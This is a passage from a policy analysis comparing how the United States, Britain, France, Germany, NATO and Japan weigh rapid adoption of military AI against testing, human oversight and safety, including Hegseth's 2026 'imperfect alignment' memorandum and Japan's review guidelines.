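The surrounding text slightly favours the bureaucratic meaning. Hegseth writes about cycle times and adoption rates just before the sentence, and orders measures of deployment speed just after it. He uses forms of the word twice more in the memorandum, both in an organisational sense, for orders "aligned with" Trump's AI Action Plan and for guidance that "aligns with" his own directives. When he discusses how models behave, he writes of "tuning" and "objectivity" instead.

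However, the strategy is about AI, and when it was written, the industry selling models to the department already commonly used "alignment" in its technical sense. The drafters probably knew that many readers would take the word that way. The text does not settle which meaning they intended, so the sentence does not prove that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned AI.

The choice of meaning matters less for testing than it seems to, because testers are among the people whose agreement a project normally needs. An official who stops waiting for agreement may also stop waiting for test results. With either meaning, Hegseth says delay is the greater risk for every system, from chatbots to targeting, without comparing the harm from delay with the harm from failure for any of them.

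### What became of the October 2024 memorandum?

When Hegseth signed his memorandum, Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued on 24 October 2024, was still in force. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls the nearly 40-page document by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. Its stated aim, in the opening section of the copy titled *National Security Memorandum on AI*, is to harness AI for national security while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A companion framework barred some uses and set minimum tests and risk checks for others.

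Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old text outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

In the new memorandum, Trump calls for both speed and safety but does not say which takes priority if they conflict. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, he wants the most advanced models available "without delay" and an end to "unnecessary barriers". Under assurance, he requires that all adopted AI be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and calls for rigorous testing and evaluation.

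Trump's deadlines balance speed and safety more evenly than Hegseth's. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, both to revise their buying procedures so that new models arrive rapidly and to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range and told agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control. The test methods need only be published "where appropriate", so the public may never see how strict they are.

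Trump defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. If Hegseth's sentence was about AI alignment, the defence department accepted in January a weakness in the quality that the president required in June. The two positions can be reconciled, because a system can be steerable without being perfectly so, but neither man says how much imperfection is acceptable.

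Trump also ordered the department to bring its policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons, into line with the June text. The department could have qualified the January sentence then, but the Navy repeated it five weeks later.

Critics of the June memorandum concentrated on rights and oversight. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum revokes some of Biden's restrictions. On testing alone, though, the June memorandum is noticeably stronger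 than the January one.

### How the Air Force and Navy responded

By February 2026, military officials were saying that the services were struggling to balance speed and safety, MeriTalk reported. The Air Force and the Navy then published their own strategies.

The Air Force's strategy of April 2026, which also covers the Space Force, does not contain the "imperfect alignment" sentence. One of its five imperatives is to "modernize assurance for an AI-paced world", with validation that keeps up with new models and protects them against attacks specific to AI. All AI systems are to have "robust fallback mechanisms" so that a mission can continue if a system fails.

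Later pages are less cautious. The Air Force wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". It will move its Data and AI Board from "a posture of risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". Staff who meet an obstacle report it to a centre that tries to remove it. If the centre fails, the case goes to the Air Force board and, if necessary, to Michael's Barrier Removal Board. Testers who think a system is going into service too early have no equivalent route.

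"Sufficient evidence" is a reasonable aim, since no test can cover everything. The Air Force also wants trustworthiness to be "commensurate with mission risk", so a maintenance forecast should need less evidence than a weapon. This comes closer to comparing risks than anything Hegseth wrote. But the "mission owners" who put AI to use will probably decide how much evidence is sufficient, and they are under pressure because the strategy makes it their "primary responsibility" "to deliver capability at speed".

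Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao's *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, made public in July 2026, adopts Hegseth's ranking outright. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes its statement that a "wartime footing" ensures that the risks of moving slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. The statement comes from a passage on handling risk and organisational hurdles as if the country were at war, so "alignment" again fits its bureaucratic meaning at least as well as its technical one.

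The Navy's main measure is "mean time to effect", the time from capturing new data to a military result. Its staff work through a five-step cycle of collecting, moving, classifying and analysing data, and then "testing and employing effects". In the last step, sailors and marines receive software updates directly, and their experience becomes data for the next round. Because testing and use are one step, the crew that depends on the system may be the first to find a fault.

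The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says Cao's strategy will also "push risk determinations to the lowest level". A junior commander knows the local situation better than an office in Washington does, but may not know that the same model has failed on another ship.

DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that an "AI War Council", due by the end of December 2026, is to approve in advance wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment. Officials can think more carefully in peacetime than under attack, but they have to give permission before they know which model it will cover or how well that model works.

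The Navy plans to run large language models on warships and with Marine units even when the enemy has cut their communications. A crew in that position could not download a corrected version or ask the developer for help, so testing before departure would matter more than usual.

### The department's reasons and the objections

Hegseth's most practical argument is that old software is also a risk. He writes that commercial models become "smarter and more robust every day" and that the department cannot work with versions that are months or years old. If he is right, a long test can keep troops on a worse model while testers examine a better one. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* quotes Michael making a broader argument for speed: "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

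The Navy bases its case for speed on recent fighting. In the strategy's foreword, Cao writes that naval forces have defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026, and have had to adapt faster than at any time in recent memory. According to the strategy, the side that learns faster will dominate a long war. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO that the strategy is "permission to sprint". The White House says earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight.

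These are good reasons to shorten tests, especially for drones and jamming, where an enemy changes methods every few weeks, but they are weaker reasons to replace testing with use. Hegseth wants to put AI "in operators' hands" and gather feedback "within days not years". That works when faults are common and users notice them, but not as well for rare, serious errors. If a targeting program makes a grave mistake once in every 10,000 uses, there is still about a 90% chance that nobody will have seen one after 1,000 uses in the field. By then the program may have spread to every brigade.

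The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) objects that Hegseth treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade and turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". In practice, this shifts the burden of proof. The 2020 principles required a project team to show that its system was reliable, whereas under the 2026 texts a test office increasingly has to show that its test justifies the delay. The Air Force also promises to challenge any non-statutory rule that "does not add direct value to the warfighter".

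The commentary also objects to the new meaning of "responsible AI". In his January speech, Hegseth defined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", employed securely and within the law. He explicitly dropped "equitable". His definition also omits traceability, reliability and the power to switch a system off, although he did not attack them. His memorandum does not mention the older principles and orders the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line, so their standing is uncertain. In April, the Air Force still cited the 2023 strategy as one of the texts it follows.

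### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth applied the same thinking to the structure of the armed forces on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. A four-star officer would lead it, with "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Each service would also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

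Hegseth plans to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Front-line units, engineers and companies would adapt equipment together, with more of the money and decisions close to the fighting. He draws this from Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt has mattered more than any one type of drone. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the command should overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. The department has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, seeking to triple its spending on autonomous warfare.

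Putting buyers, testers and users under one commander could improve some kinds of safety. Soldiers whose drones crash will demand better ones, and they would have a say in the purchase. But a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would also oversee the tests that might delay them. The key detail in the final plan is therefore whether an independent office keeps the power to stop a system.

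The command still needs legislation, and Hegseth has given a team called Project Agincourt until 1 October 2027 to make it operational. The team's leaders set out the next steps on 30 November in a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They intend to consult Congress on the new powers by 31 December and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, they write, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

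## How do Britain, France, Germany and NATO balance rapid adoption with safety?

British and NATO officials mostly deny that speed and safety conflict. They argue that armed forces adopt AI faster when people trust it, and that testing helps earn that trust. French ministers also want speed, but they add a third aim, national control of the technology. Since 2025 British ministers have moved towards Hegseth's view that delay is the main danger, but they have not repeated his statement on imperfect alignment or announced a board to waive tests.

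### Britain in 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) addresses the trade-off between speed and safety most directly in a passage on assurance. It says "We must strike the right risk balance" between AI that is "safe, robust, effective and cyber-secure" and delivery "at the pace of relevance", which for some algorithms means within hours. It doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict. The ministry hopes to make testing quicker and less risky by using digital models and simulations, so that it has to make this choice less often.

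The UK Ministry of Defence explains its optimism in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement from the same month. It argues that safe and reliable use of AI "doesn't impede innovation", because the armed forces depend on companies, allies, their own personnel and the public, who may all stop cooperating if they lose trust in the military. The ministry also expects clear rules to save time, since a project team that finds legal and safety problems early can be bolder with the rest of its design.

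This makes trust a condition of adopting AI quickly, but trust is a poor measure of safety. Soldiers may trust a program they have never seen fail more than a better one they have seen fail once. If trust were the only reason to test, a ministry could stop testing once everyone felt confident. British officials guard against this by aiming for "justified trust" and by requiring AI to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". This reliability requirement is the last of their five ethical principles, after human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and the mitigation of bias and harm.

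The ministry's officials are less convincing when they compare AI with electricity. They write that people who plan a major system don't normally begin by debating whether electricity will make it unsafe, because engineers deal with that during design. The ministry wants to treat AI similarly and warns against "early self-imposed limitations". But engineers can predict what electricity will do, and the officials themselves list unpredictability among the main problems with AI. A team that starts with a bold aim and leaves safety until later may spend years on something that cannot be made safe.

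The stronger protection is that a named person can refuse a system. Each activity that could kill people has a "duty holder", who should not accept an AI system unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to the risk. A separate Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces safety regulations. Where the armed forces are exempt from British safety law, the ministry's policy is to achieve results "at least as good" as the law requires, "so far as practicable", whereas Hegseth's waivers carry no duty to find a substitute.

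The ministry also promises to keep AI risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety law, this generally means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. ALARP therefore favours testing more than a plain comparison of costs does. In the earlier invented example of a weapon in a war that is going badly, the 80 million dollar cost of delaying the weapon to test it outweighed the expected loss of 50 million from skipping the test. Under ALARP, the ministry would probably still run the test, because 80 million is not grossly out of proportion to 50 million.

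Other passages favour speed. Officials want an organisation "prepared to tolerate increased risk". The context is office culture and learning by doing, so they probably mean the risk of failed projects more than the risk of accidents. They say there must be no "race to the bottom" in military AI, then describe their "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues and related procedures "do not impede" legitimate development.

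Britain's Ministry of Defence puts speed ahead of direct human control in some cases. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but a person can provide it by setting a system's limits in advance. The ministry says constant supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". For example, a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react. This exception is reasonable for a narrow, well-rehearsed task, but officials leave open how far it extends.

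### Britain since 2025

Three years later, ministers wrote about speed in much stronger terms. In his foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), John Healey, then defence secretary, wrote that whoever gets new technology to its forces "the quickest will win". The outside experts who led the review called for innovation "at wartime pace". Both statements rest on an unstated assumption that the technology will work when it arrives.

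Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) argues that buying software or drones should take three months, because adversaries field new equipment in the time Britain takes to draft a requirement. It says this "will require different risk appetite". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence opened a three-month procurement lane for software and AI in April 2026. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million had taken an average of 6.5 years to award.

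Ministries can buy systems faster without testing them less. Much of those 6.5 years may have been spent on paperwork, and officials can sign a contract first and test afterwards. But a ministry will find it harder to reject a system it has already paid for, so faster purchasing is safest where the contract lets officials cancel after a failed trial.

In a letter to all staff on 10 June 2026, Healey and four other senior leaders, including the chief of the defence staff, wrote, "We must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" (UK Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They mention safety only briefly, saying that AI, "applied responsibly and ethically", is essential to deterring, fighting and winning. They warn that Britain will lose its operational advantage if it moves too slowly, but don't say what happens if a system goes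 into service too early.

Only two of the letter's 22 actions deal directly with safe or lawful use. One is to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI. The other is to work with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, to "explore" ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Unlike the American remedy, this would shorten testing without exempting anyone from it. It is very ambitious because a model that translates documents well may still misread a radar picture, so testers would need evidence for each task, not just a general score.

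The leaders also want staff to move "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI" and to have AI objectives in their annual goals. Some scepticism is useful, particularly if staff are the only check on what a chatbot writes. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If managers reward staff for using AI but don't record where they use it, they will struggle to find out how often the checking fails.

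By July 2026 Dan Jarvis was defence secretary, and he signed the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). The plan's AI chapter begins with the review's claim that the fastest adopter wins. It then divides £300 million over four years among four AI programmes:

| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Rapid delivery of AI for intelligence, planning, electronic warfare and drone swarms |
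| Project FRONTIER and related work | £100 million | Advanced AI, mostly to support decisions |
| Land AI C2 | £80 million | Help for army commanders |
| Underwater AI | £20 million | Analysis of surveillance data |

Much more AI spending is in other programmes, including over £5 billion for autonomous systems. The chapter lists no separate sum for testing, although each programme's budget may cover it.

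Taskforce RAID reports directly to the chief of the defence staff and has "permissions and operating freedoms" that let it deliver as fast as developers work. Officials don't say which rules these freedoms cover. They have little effect on safety if they only exempt the taskforce from purchasing rules, but if they cover certification, it has something close to a standing waiver. Its projects run in sprints of six to nine months. That is far slower than Hegseth's 30 days for new commercial models and leaves time for a serious trial.

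Safety appears near the end of the chapter, where the ministry promises policy frameworks for "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI" and calls them "critical to securing and maintaining the trust" of staff, government and society. This repeats the 2022 argument, but the ministry has only promised the frameworks, while the taskforce is already at work. Existing rules, JSP 936, apply in the meantime, and even the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* warns readers not to "inadvertently handicap" research and development.

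Britain has not formally relaxed its safety rules to speed up adoption, but ministers now put more emphasis on speed, and officials will probably take this into account when deciding how long to spend on a trial. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes the approach as full integration with "no brakes" and calls for mandatory testing and more openness. It also describes an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This data could make systems more reliable, though perhaps not in the Arctic or at sea.

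Cole and Wilkinson also worry about dependence on the United States. Some British policymakers fear a "kill switch" that would let Washington or an American company cut off technology British forces rely on. The June letter calls for US government help in obtaining the best American models, but also for Britain to avoid becoming tied to one supplier. Tinline (2026) argues in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the alliance. France committed to developing its own AI earlier and more firmly than Britain.

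### France: national control as a third aim

French ministers, much like the British, started with the goal of operational superiority. In a 2019 speech reproduced by Decideo, the armed forces minister called AI "indispensable" for guaranteeing that superiority and pointed out that the armies of the main powers were already refining their algorithms. The ministry's AI task force published its report later that year.

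By 2024 independence had become just as prominent. In *Ordre du jour*, Sébastien Lecornu (2024), then the minister, announced a defence AI agency, AMIAD, and compared it with the atomic energy commission that France founded in 1945. He wanted France to be one of three indispensable nations in mastering AI, and to take charge of its destiny "rather than suffer it". France built its own nuclear weapons so that its security would not depend on an ally's decision, and the comparison suggests that Lecornu wanted the same independence in AI.

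AMIAD opened on 1 May 2024 and reports directly to the minister, according to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*. Its main task is to turn experiments into robust tools that the forces can use. AMIAD's slides, *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), describe its mission as speeding up the use of AI to increase operational superiority, or, in short, to "put AI into production". Neither version mentions testing, although "robust" tools would presumably need it. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces had counted over 400 uses of AI, from ideas to working systems, and its *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* states the goal of bringing them to maturity faster.

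At a parliamentary hearing on 29 January 2025, the director of France's defence AI agency told deputies that possible adversaries might adopt AI "without necessarily asking themselves the same ethical questions" as France, and that this obliges France to keep up, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025). British officials made the same argument for speed in 2022, when they expected adversaries to use AI in ways that Britain would consider unsafe. The director didn't propose dropping France's ethical questions, but he also didn't explain what France should do if answering them makes it slower than a rival to adopt AI.

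France may give a fuller account of how it balances rapid adoption with safety in a text that the public cannot read. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2024) cites its AI strategy as an instruction of 18 January 2024, with a reference number containing the letters "DR", the usual French mark for restricted distribution. Outsiders therefore know the strategy mainly through speeches, hearings and press material, in which ministers have good reason to emphasise ambition.

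France is putting more than 2 billion euros into defence AI by 2030 to stay independent, including a supercomputer called Asgard, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the same hearing. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d’une plateforme d’IA générative multiservices* describes the ministry's own chatbot platform as "secure and sovereign". The ministry also has a three-year agreement with the French company Mistral AI, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making* (2026). Catherine Vautrin, a later minister, has called defence AI an essential security interest, according to AASSDN's *L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*.

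National control can slow adoption, because an army that insists on French systems may have to wait while others buy a better American model. It can also help safety, because engineers who hold a model's code and training records can examine it more closely than a customer who sees only its outputs. They can also keep using a version that has passed its tests, whereas a foreign supplier might replace it. But being French doesn't make a model more reliable, and a ministry with few acceptable suppliers may hesitate to reject a weak product. French officials have said clearly that they will pay more for independence, but their public texts don't show that they would accept extra delay for testing.

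### Germany: 30 tools under review

The most informative recent evidence on Germany is a plan to buy equipment. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, are examining 30 AI tools intended to speed up battlefield decisions, according to The News International's *AI on battlefield?* (2026). The article describes the tools as "under review" and says their use depends on an evaluation, although its headline says Germany will deploy all 30 from 2027.

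Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber command, was cautious about the dates. "The exploration is ongoing," he said, adding that he was "optimistic" about having a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, at least six months after his statement. Full use should follow in 2028, perhaps a year after the prototype.

The timetable gives the Bundeswehr time to test, and a choice among 30 products makes it easier to turn down a bad one. But whether the evaluation protects anyone depends on what it measures, because a contest that rewards the fastest analysis of drone images could pick a tool that makes more mistakes. Daum gave no pass mark and didn't say whether Germany would postpone the 2028 date if every candidate did badly, so this evidence doesn't show whether Germany would put speed or safety first.

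Germany also shares some of France's preference for suppliers close to home. Most of the tools come from German companies, and the French firm ChapsVision is among the few foreign competitors. Daum said in April 2026 that the Bundeswehr would not buy Maven Smart System, the American platform that the United States and some NATO allies already use. Germany has probably accepted some delay by not buying Maven, though the report doesn't connect that decision with safety.

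### NATO's principles and its largest member

In 2021 NATO governments committed to six principles for responsible military AI. The most demanding, reliability, requires each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and its safety to be "subject to testing and assurance" within those uses for as long as it is in service. Another principle, governability, means much the same as it does in the Pentagon's 2020 principles. NATO also promised to assess risks before it deploys AI of its own.

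NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after chatbots had become widespread. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the alliance released only a summary at the time. In the summary, NATO calls it vital to use the new technologies, "where applicable, as soon as possible". A few paragraphs later, it commits to "accelerate the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner", as long as it keeps to its principles. This seems to mean that governments may speed up only what meets those principles, so on paper safety takes priority over speed.

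NATO promised testing before it had the means to do it. Three years after adopting the reliability principle, it still needed to "strengthen its understanding" of which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies existed, and it aimed to assemble "key elements" of a testing network. It also did not explain how to apply the principle to the newest models, which it describes as "multi-purpose". A model that can translate, plan and write code has no single well-defined use. Taken literally, the principle would require separate evidence for each job, which is sensible but slow.

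NATO still presents the 2021 and 2024 texts as its AI strategies. In 2022 it set up a Data and AI Review Board to put its six principles into practice. Its plan for autonomous systems calls the principles a "common baseline to assure trustworthiness and interoperability", interoperability being the ability of allied forces to work together. The principles resemble the five that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which made them easy for Washington to accept, but they resemble current American language much less.

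| NATO, 2021 | Pentagon, 2020 | Hegseth's definition of responsible AI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | Kept |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | Word kept, but it now means truthful, secure and lawful AI |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | Absent |
| Reliability | Reliable | Absent |
| Governability | Governable | Absent |
| Bias mitigation | Equitable | Explicitly dropped |

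The United States endorsed the NATO principles in 2021, and its new definition of one phrase doesn't withdraw that endorsement. But the principles are soft law, and allied governments left each other a great deal of freedom when they wrote them. The governments called the principles a "baseline" that does not "affect or supersede" existing obligations. They also allowed systems to pass through "NATO and/or national certification procedures", so the United States can certify its own systems by its own rules, even after Michael's board has removed some of the tests from those rules. An American system could then satisfy the wording of the reliability principle with much less evidence than a British or German officer would expect.

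Allies can therefore infer less from the principles than they once could. In 2021, an ally that heard an American system was "responsible" could reasonably assume that engineers had tested it for a defined use and that someone could turn it off, but now it has to ask. NATO cannot easily fix this with a stricter text, because it decides by consensus and the United States could refuse. European governments can still write the principles into their own contracts and demand test results before they connect an American system to theirs. If the United States declines to share the results, they will have to repeat the tests themselves or trust an ally that now worries most about delay.

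## How do Japan, South Korea and India balance military AI adoption with safety?

Japan's defence ministry reviews research on AI weapons and refuses to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Its limits are less clear for AI that advises commanders, the area where it most wants speed. Japan and South Korea are also short of recruits, so delaying AI adoption puts them at a disadvantage whatever their rivals do. India published criteria for evaluating military AI in 2024.

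### Japan's first policy, July 2024

Japan's defence ministry began its first AI policy by describing the technology's limits (防衛省, 2024). It noted that AI learns from past data, so its answers are less dependable in unprecedented situations, and that it cannot identify the problem itself. The ministry concluded that a task suits AI if people have identified the problem, a right answer (or something that looks like one) exists, AI has a function that can solve the problem, and there are enough good data to learn from.

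Applied strictly, these conditions would exclude many uses of AI. Testers can score a program that identifies missiles on radar, because each object either is a missile or isn't. By the ministry's own reasoning, advice on what to do next is among the hardest uses to test, since nobody can look up, for example, which of two islands a commander should have reinforced. Yet command and control is one of the policy's seven fields for AI, and the ministry wants AI there to suggest courses of action and improve targeting.

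The policy was only partly cautious. The ministry already wanted faster decisions and encouraged staff to try AI outside the seven fields. It concluded the policy by describing a choice between an efficient organisation and one that falls behind. The ministry was most careful about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, which it planned to introduce while reducing the risks as far as possible.

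### The 2025 guideline, step by step

The ministry also promised rules for research on AI equipment, and issued them in June 2025. Its overview, 防衛省's *責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025), gives them two purposes: to ensure that research complies with the law and fits international discussions, and to let companies predict what the ministry will accept, so that more take part. Like the British, Japanese officials expect clear rules to help adoption.

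Suppose a team wants to develop an armed drone boat that uses AI to recognise targets. Its project would go through three steps.

1. Officials sort the project by risk. It is high-risk if the AI's output affects a function with destructive power, and low-risk if it does not. The boat is high-risk because its AI helps decide what the weapon hits. A program that only predicts when the boat's engine needs repair would be low-risk, and a self-check would be enough.
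2. A legal and policy review decides whether the project may go ahead. Reviewers reject a weapon if its developers cannot ensure compliance with international humanitarian law and other law, or if it is a fully autonomous lethal weapon beyond human involvement.
3. A technical review examines how well the team manages the risks. It has seven requirements: clear human responsibility, operators who understand the system, fairness, verifiability and transparency, reliability and effectiveness, safety, and once again compliance with the law.

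The second step is the strongest check in Japan's published texts because reviewers can stop a project before it has produced anything, when the ministry has spent little and can most easily reject it. However, the legal test excludes only projects for which compliance "cannot be ensured". Read literally, this wording lets reviewers reject a project only if they find that compliance is impossible, and it doesn't require the team to prove that the project will comply. Reviewers may be stricter in practice.

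The first step matters most for command systems. For example, a program might rank possible targets for an officer, who then orders an attack. Its output affects what the weapon destroys, but only through the officer's decision. If officials count that indirect effect, the program is high-risk and gets both reviews. Otherwise it needs only a self-check, even though it may influence every strike in a campaign. The short definition in the overview fits either reading, but counting any system that recommends targets as high-risk would be safer.

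The Japan Times reports two other weaknesses. Ministry officials do the screening, which raises doubts about its objectivity, and they rely on companies to disclose data that may be commercially valuable. Outside experts can only advise. Even an independent reviewer will struggle to judge a model's reliability without knowing how the company trained it, so the ministry would probably gain more from requiring disclosure in its research contracts than from changing who sits on the panel.

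The guideline applies only to research and development, so the forces could adopt a finished foreign product, or staff could use a commercial chatbot for planning, without going through these steps. The ministry plans to revise the guideline over time. In April 2026, its advisers on the Defense Science and Technology Board wrote that Japan had only begun to make rules for AI in equipment, and they wanted experience from real use to inform later versions.

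### The Vision of November 2026

The *Defense AI Vision* puts human judgment first among its five principles. According to 日本時事新聞, under the third principle, on safety and reliability, officials should be able to trace which data and processing influenced a decision, as far as is technically possible and reasonable.

The Japanese originals show that Japan's defence ministry has made its wording on the human role firmer. In 2024 it asked readers to bear in mind that human involvement needs to be ensured, which is milder than the "must" in the English news report. In 2026 it states that humans bear final command and responsibility. The accompanying duties to supervise AI and be able to intervene add more than the firmer tone does. The ministry also promises training against over-trust and tells staff to compare AI suggestions with other information.

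For command, the ministry writes that AI should organise information and narrow down the options so that a commander can decide sooner. It is not aiming for a system in which AI makes the judgments. The commander should be able to see the assumptions behind a suggestion, the information used, and how certain it is, "as far as possible". That qualification could permit systems that fall well short of this, because current models can produce fluent explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

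In other areas, the ministry has become less cautious. It no longer wants uncertainty about what is allowed to keep staff from using AI, and it will consider AI for highly confidential information once protections are in place. Both changes are reasonable, but they shift the ministry's focus from the risks of AI, which the 2024 policy treated as the problem, to its non-use.

Japan differs most from the United States in how it measures success. Under Hegseth's memorandum, the measures are deployment speed and usage. The Japanese ministry plans to compare missions before and after adopting AI, looking at the quality and speed of decisions, the safety of personnel and total cost. It says it will not judge success by how many AI systems it has introduced. At set points, managers will decide whether to continue, expand, change or end each project. A unit that makes faster but worse decisions should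 therefore be judged a failure, provided someone measures quality. That is much harder than timing a decision, and the ministry has left the numbers to a later plan.

The ministry also counts reassessment and human checking as part of a system's cost. This keeps testing from being an afterthought, but it makes well-tested systems look more expensive when money is tight. 小島 cites a Kyodo News report that the government may limit defence spending to just under 60 trillion yen over the five years from fiscal 2027, compared with the ministry's own estimate of 70 to 80 trillion.

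### Keeping up with American forces

The ministry's September 2026 analysis of the war with Iran linked speed to Japan's alliance with the United States. Jiji Press reported an official's warning that working together would be difficult if Japan's Self-Defense Forces could not keep up. The ministry called for maximum use of AI "while maintaining human involvement".

The worry is serious, because if an American headquarters assigns targets within minutes and its Japanese counterpart needs an hour, American officers will be tempted to act alone, perhaps from bases in Japan. But the ministry has chosen a standard it does not control, and each test that Hegseth's board waives could widen the gap that Japanese officials feel they have to close. The pressure to cut safety here passes from one ally to another and does not require either to distrust the other, whereas in the race models a state cuts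 safety because a rival might win.

Japan can close part of the gap without reducing its checks. The 2024 policy describes ground, maritime and air forces that each built their own information systems, and the *Vision* makes an inventory of the ministry's data an early priority. An officer who waits forty minutes for another service's radar data gains more from a common data format than from a faster algorithm. Common formats still need security checks, but using them doesn't require anyone to trust untested AI recommendations.

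The timetable for command software is less reassuring. Japan's Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have been developing a new system since fiscal 2024, according to the Defense Science and Technology Board. It should enter operation around March 2027, and the board expects trials in the individual services only after that. Engineers will presumably have tested it by then, but the units that depend on it would discover its faults while using it. This is hard to reconcile with the *Vision*, which puts testing before introduction, unless the first months of operation are effectively a trial.

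Japan's government is also considering Japanese-made AI for the forces' command system, which would be the first AI in it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026). Officials hope for faster, more accurate decisions and independence from foreign suppliers. The defence ministry listed AI first among nine priorities in its fiscal 2027 budget request, according to 防衛省's *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), though the order is weak evidence of priority. The request also sets a five-year deadline for transforming Japan's defence power.

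One opponent of the plan, the Communist upper house member Taku Yamazoe, called on the government on 1 December 2026 to stop introducing AI into military command, according to *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026) in his party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. A complete halt would remove the danger that commanders defer to a faulty recommendation, but it would also rule out much less risky uses, such as merging radar tracks into one map. Limiting the halt to software that recommends targets would keep most of the protection and still allow those uses.

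### Does human responsibility limit what Japan may field?

The sentence on ultimate responsibility rules out almost nothing by itself, since a government can name a responsible officer for any weapon. In the Japanese texts, only the refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons and the legal review that applies that refusal to research projects clearly exclude any system. Both still allow a wide range of weapons that choose their own targets within limits a person has set.

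The requirement for supervision and intervention could exclude more weapons, depending on how the ministry applies it. If it is a condition of design, engineers must show that an operator can notice a fault and stop the system in time, which rules out weapons that act too fast. If it only describes good practice, such a weapon could be approved with a stop button, and the operator would be blamed for failures they had no time to prevent. The *Vision* does not specify at which stage of which missions people must supervise or intervene, so that will depend on the implementation plan.

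Supervision also needs people, and Japan is adopting AI partly because it lacks them. In a hypothetical command post that receives 120 AI suggestions an hour, each needing three minutes to check properly, six officers would have to do nothing else. With only two officers, the post would have one minute for each suggestion. It could slow the flow of suggestions, but that would give up speed. It could check only the most dangerous ones, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them. Or it could check everything badly, which would keep humans formally responsible but remove most of the value of that responsibility.

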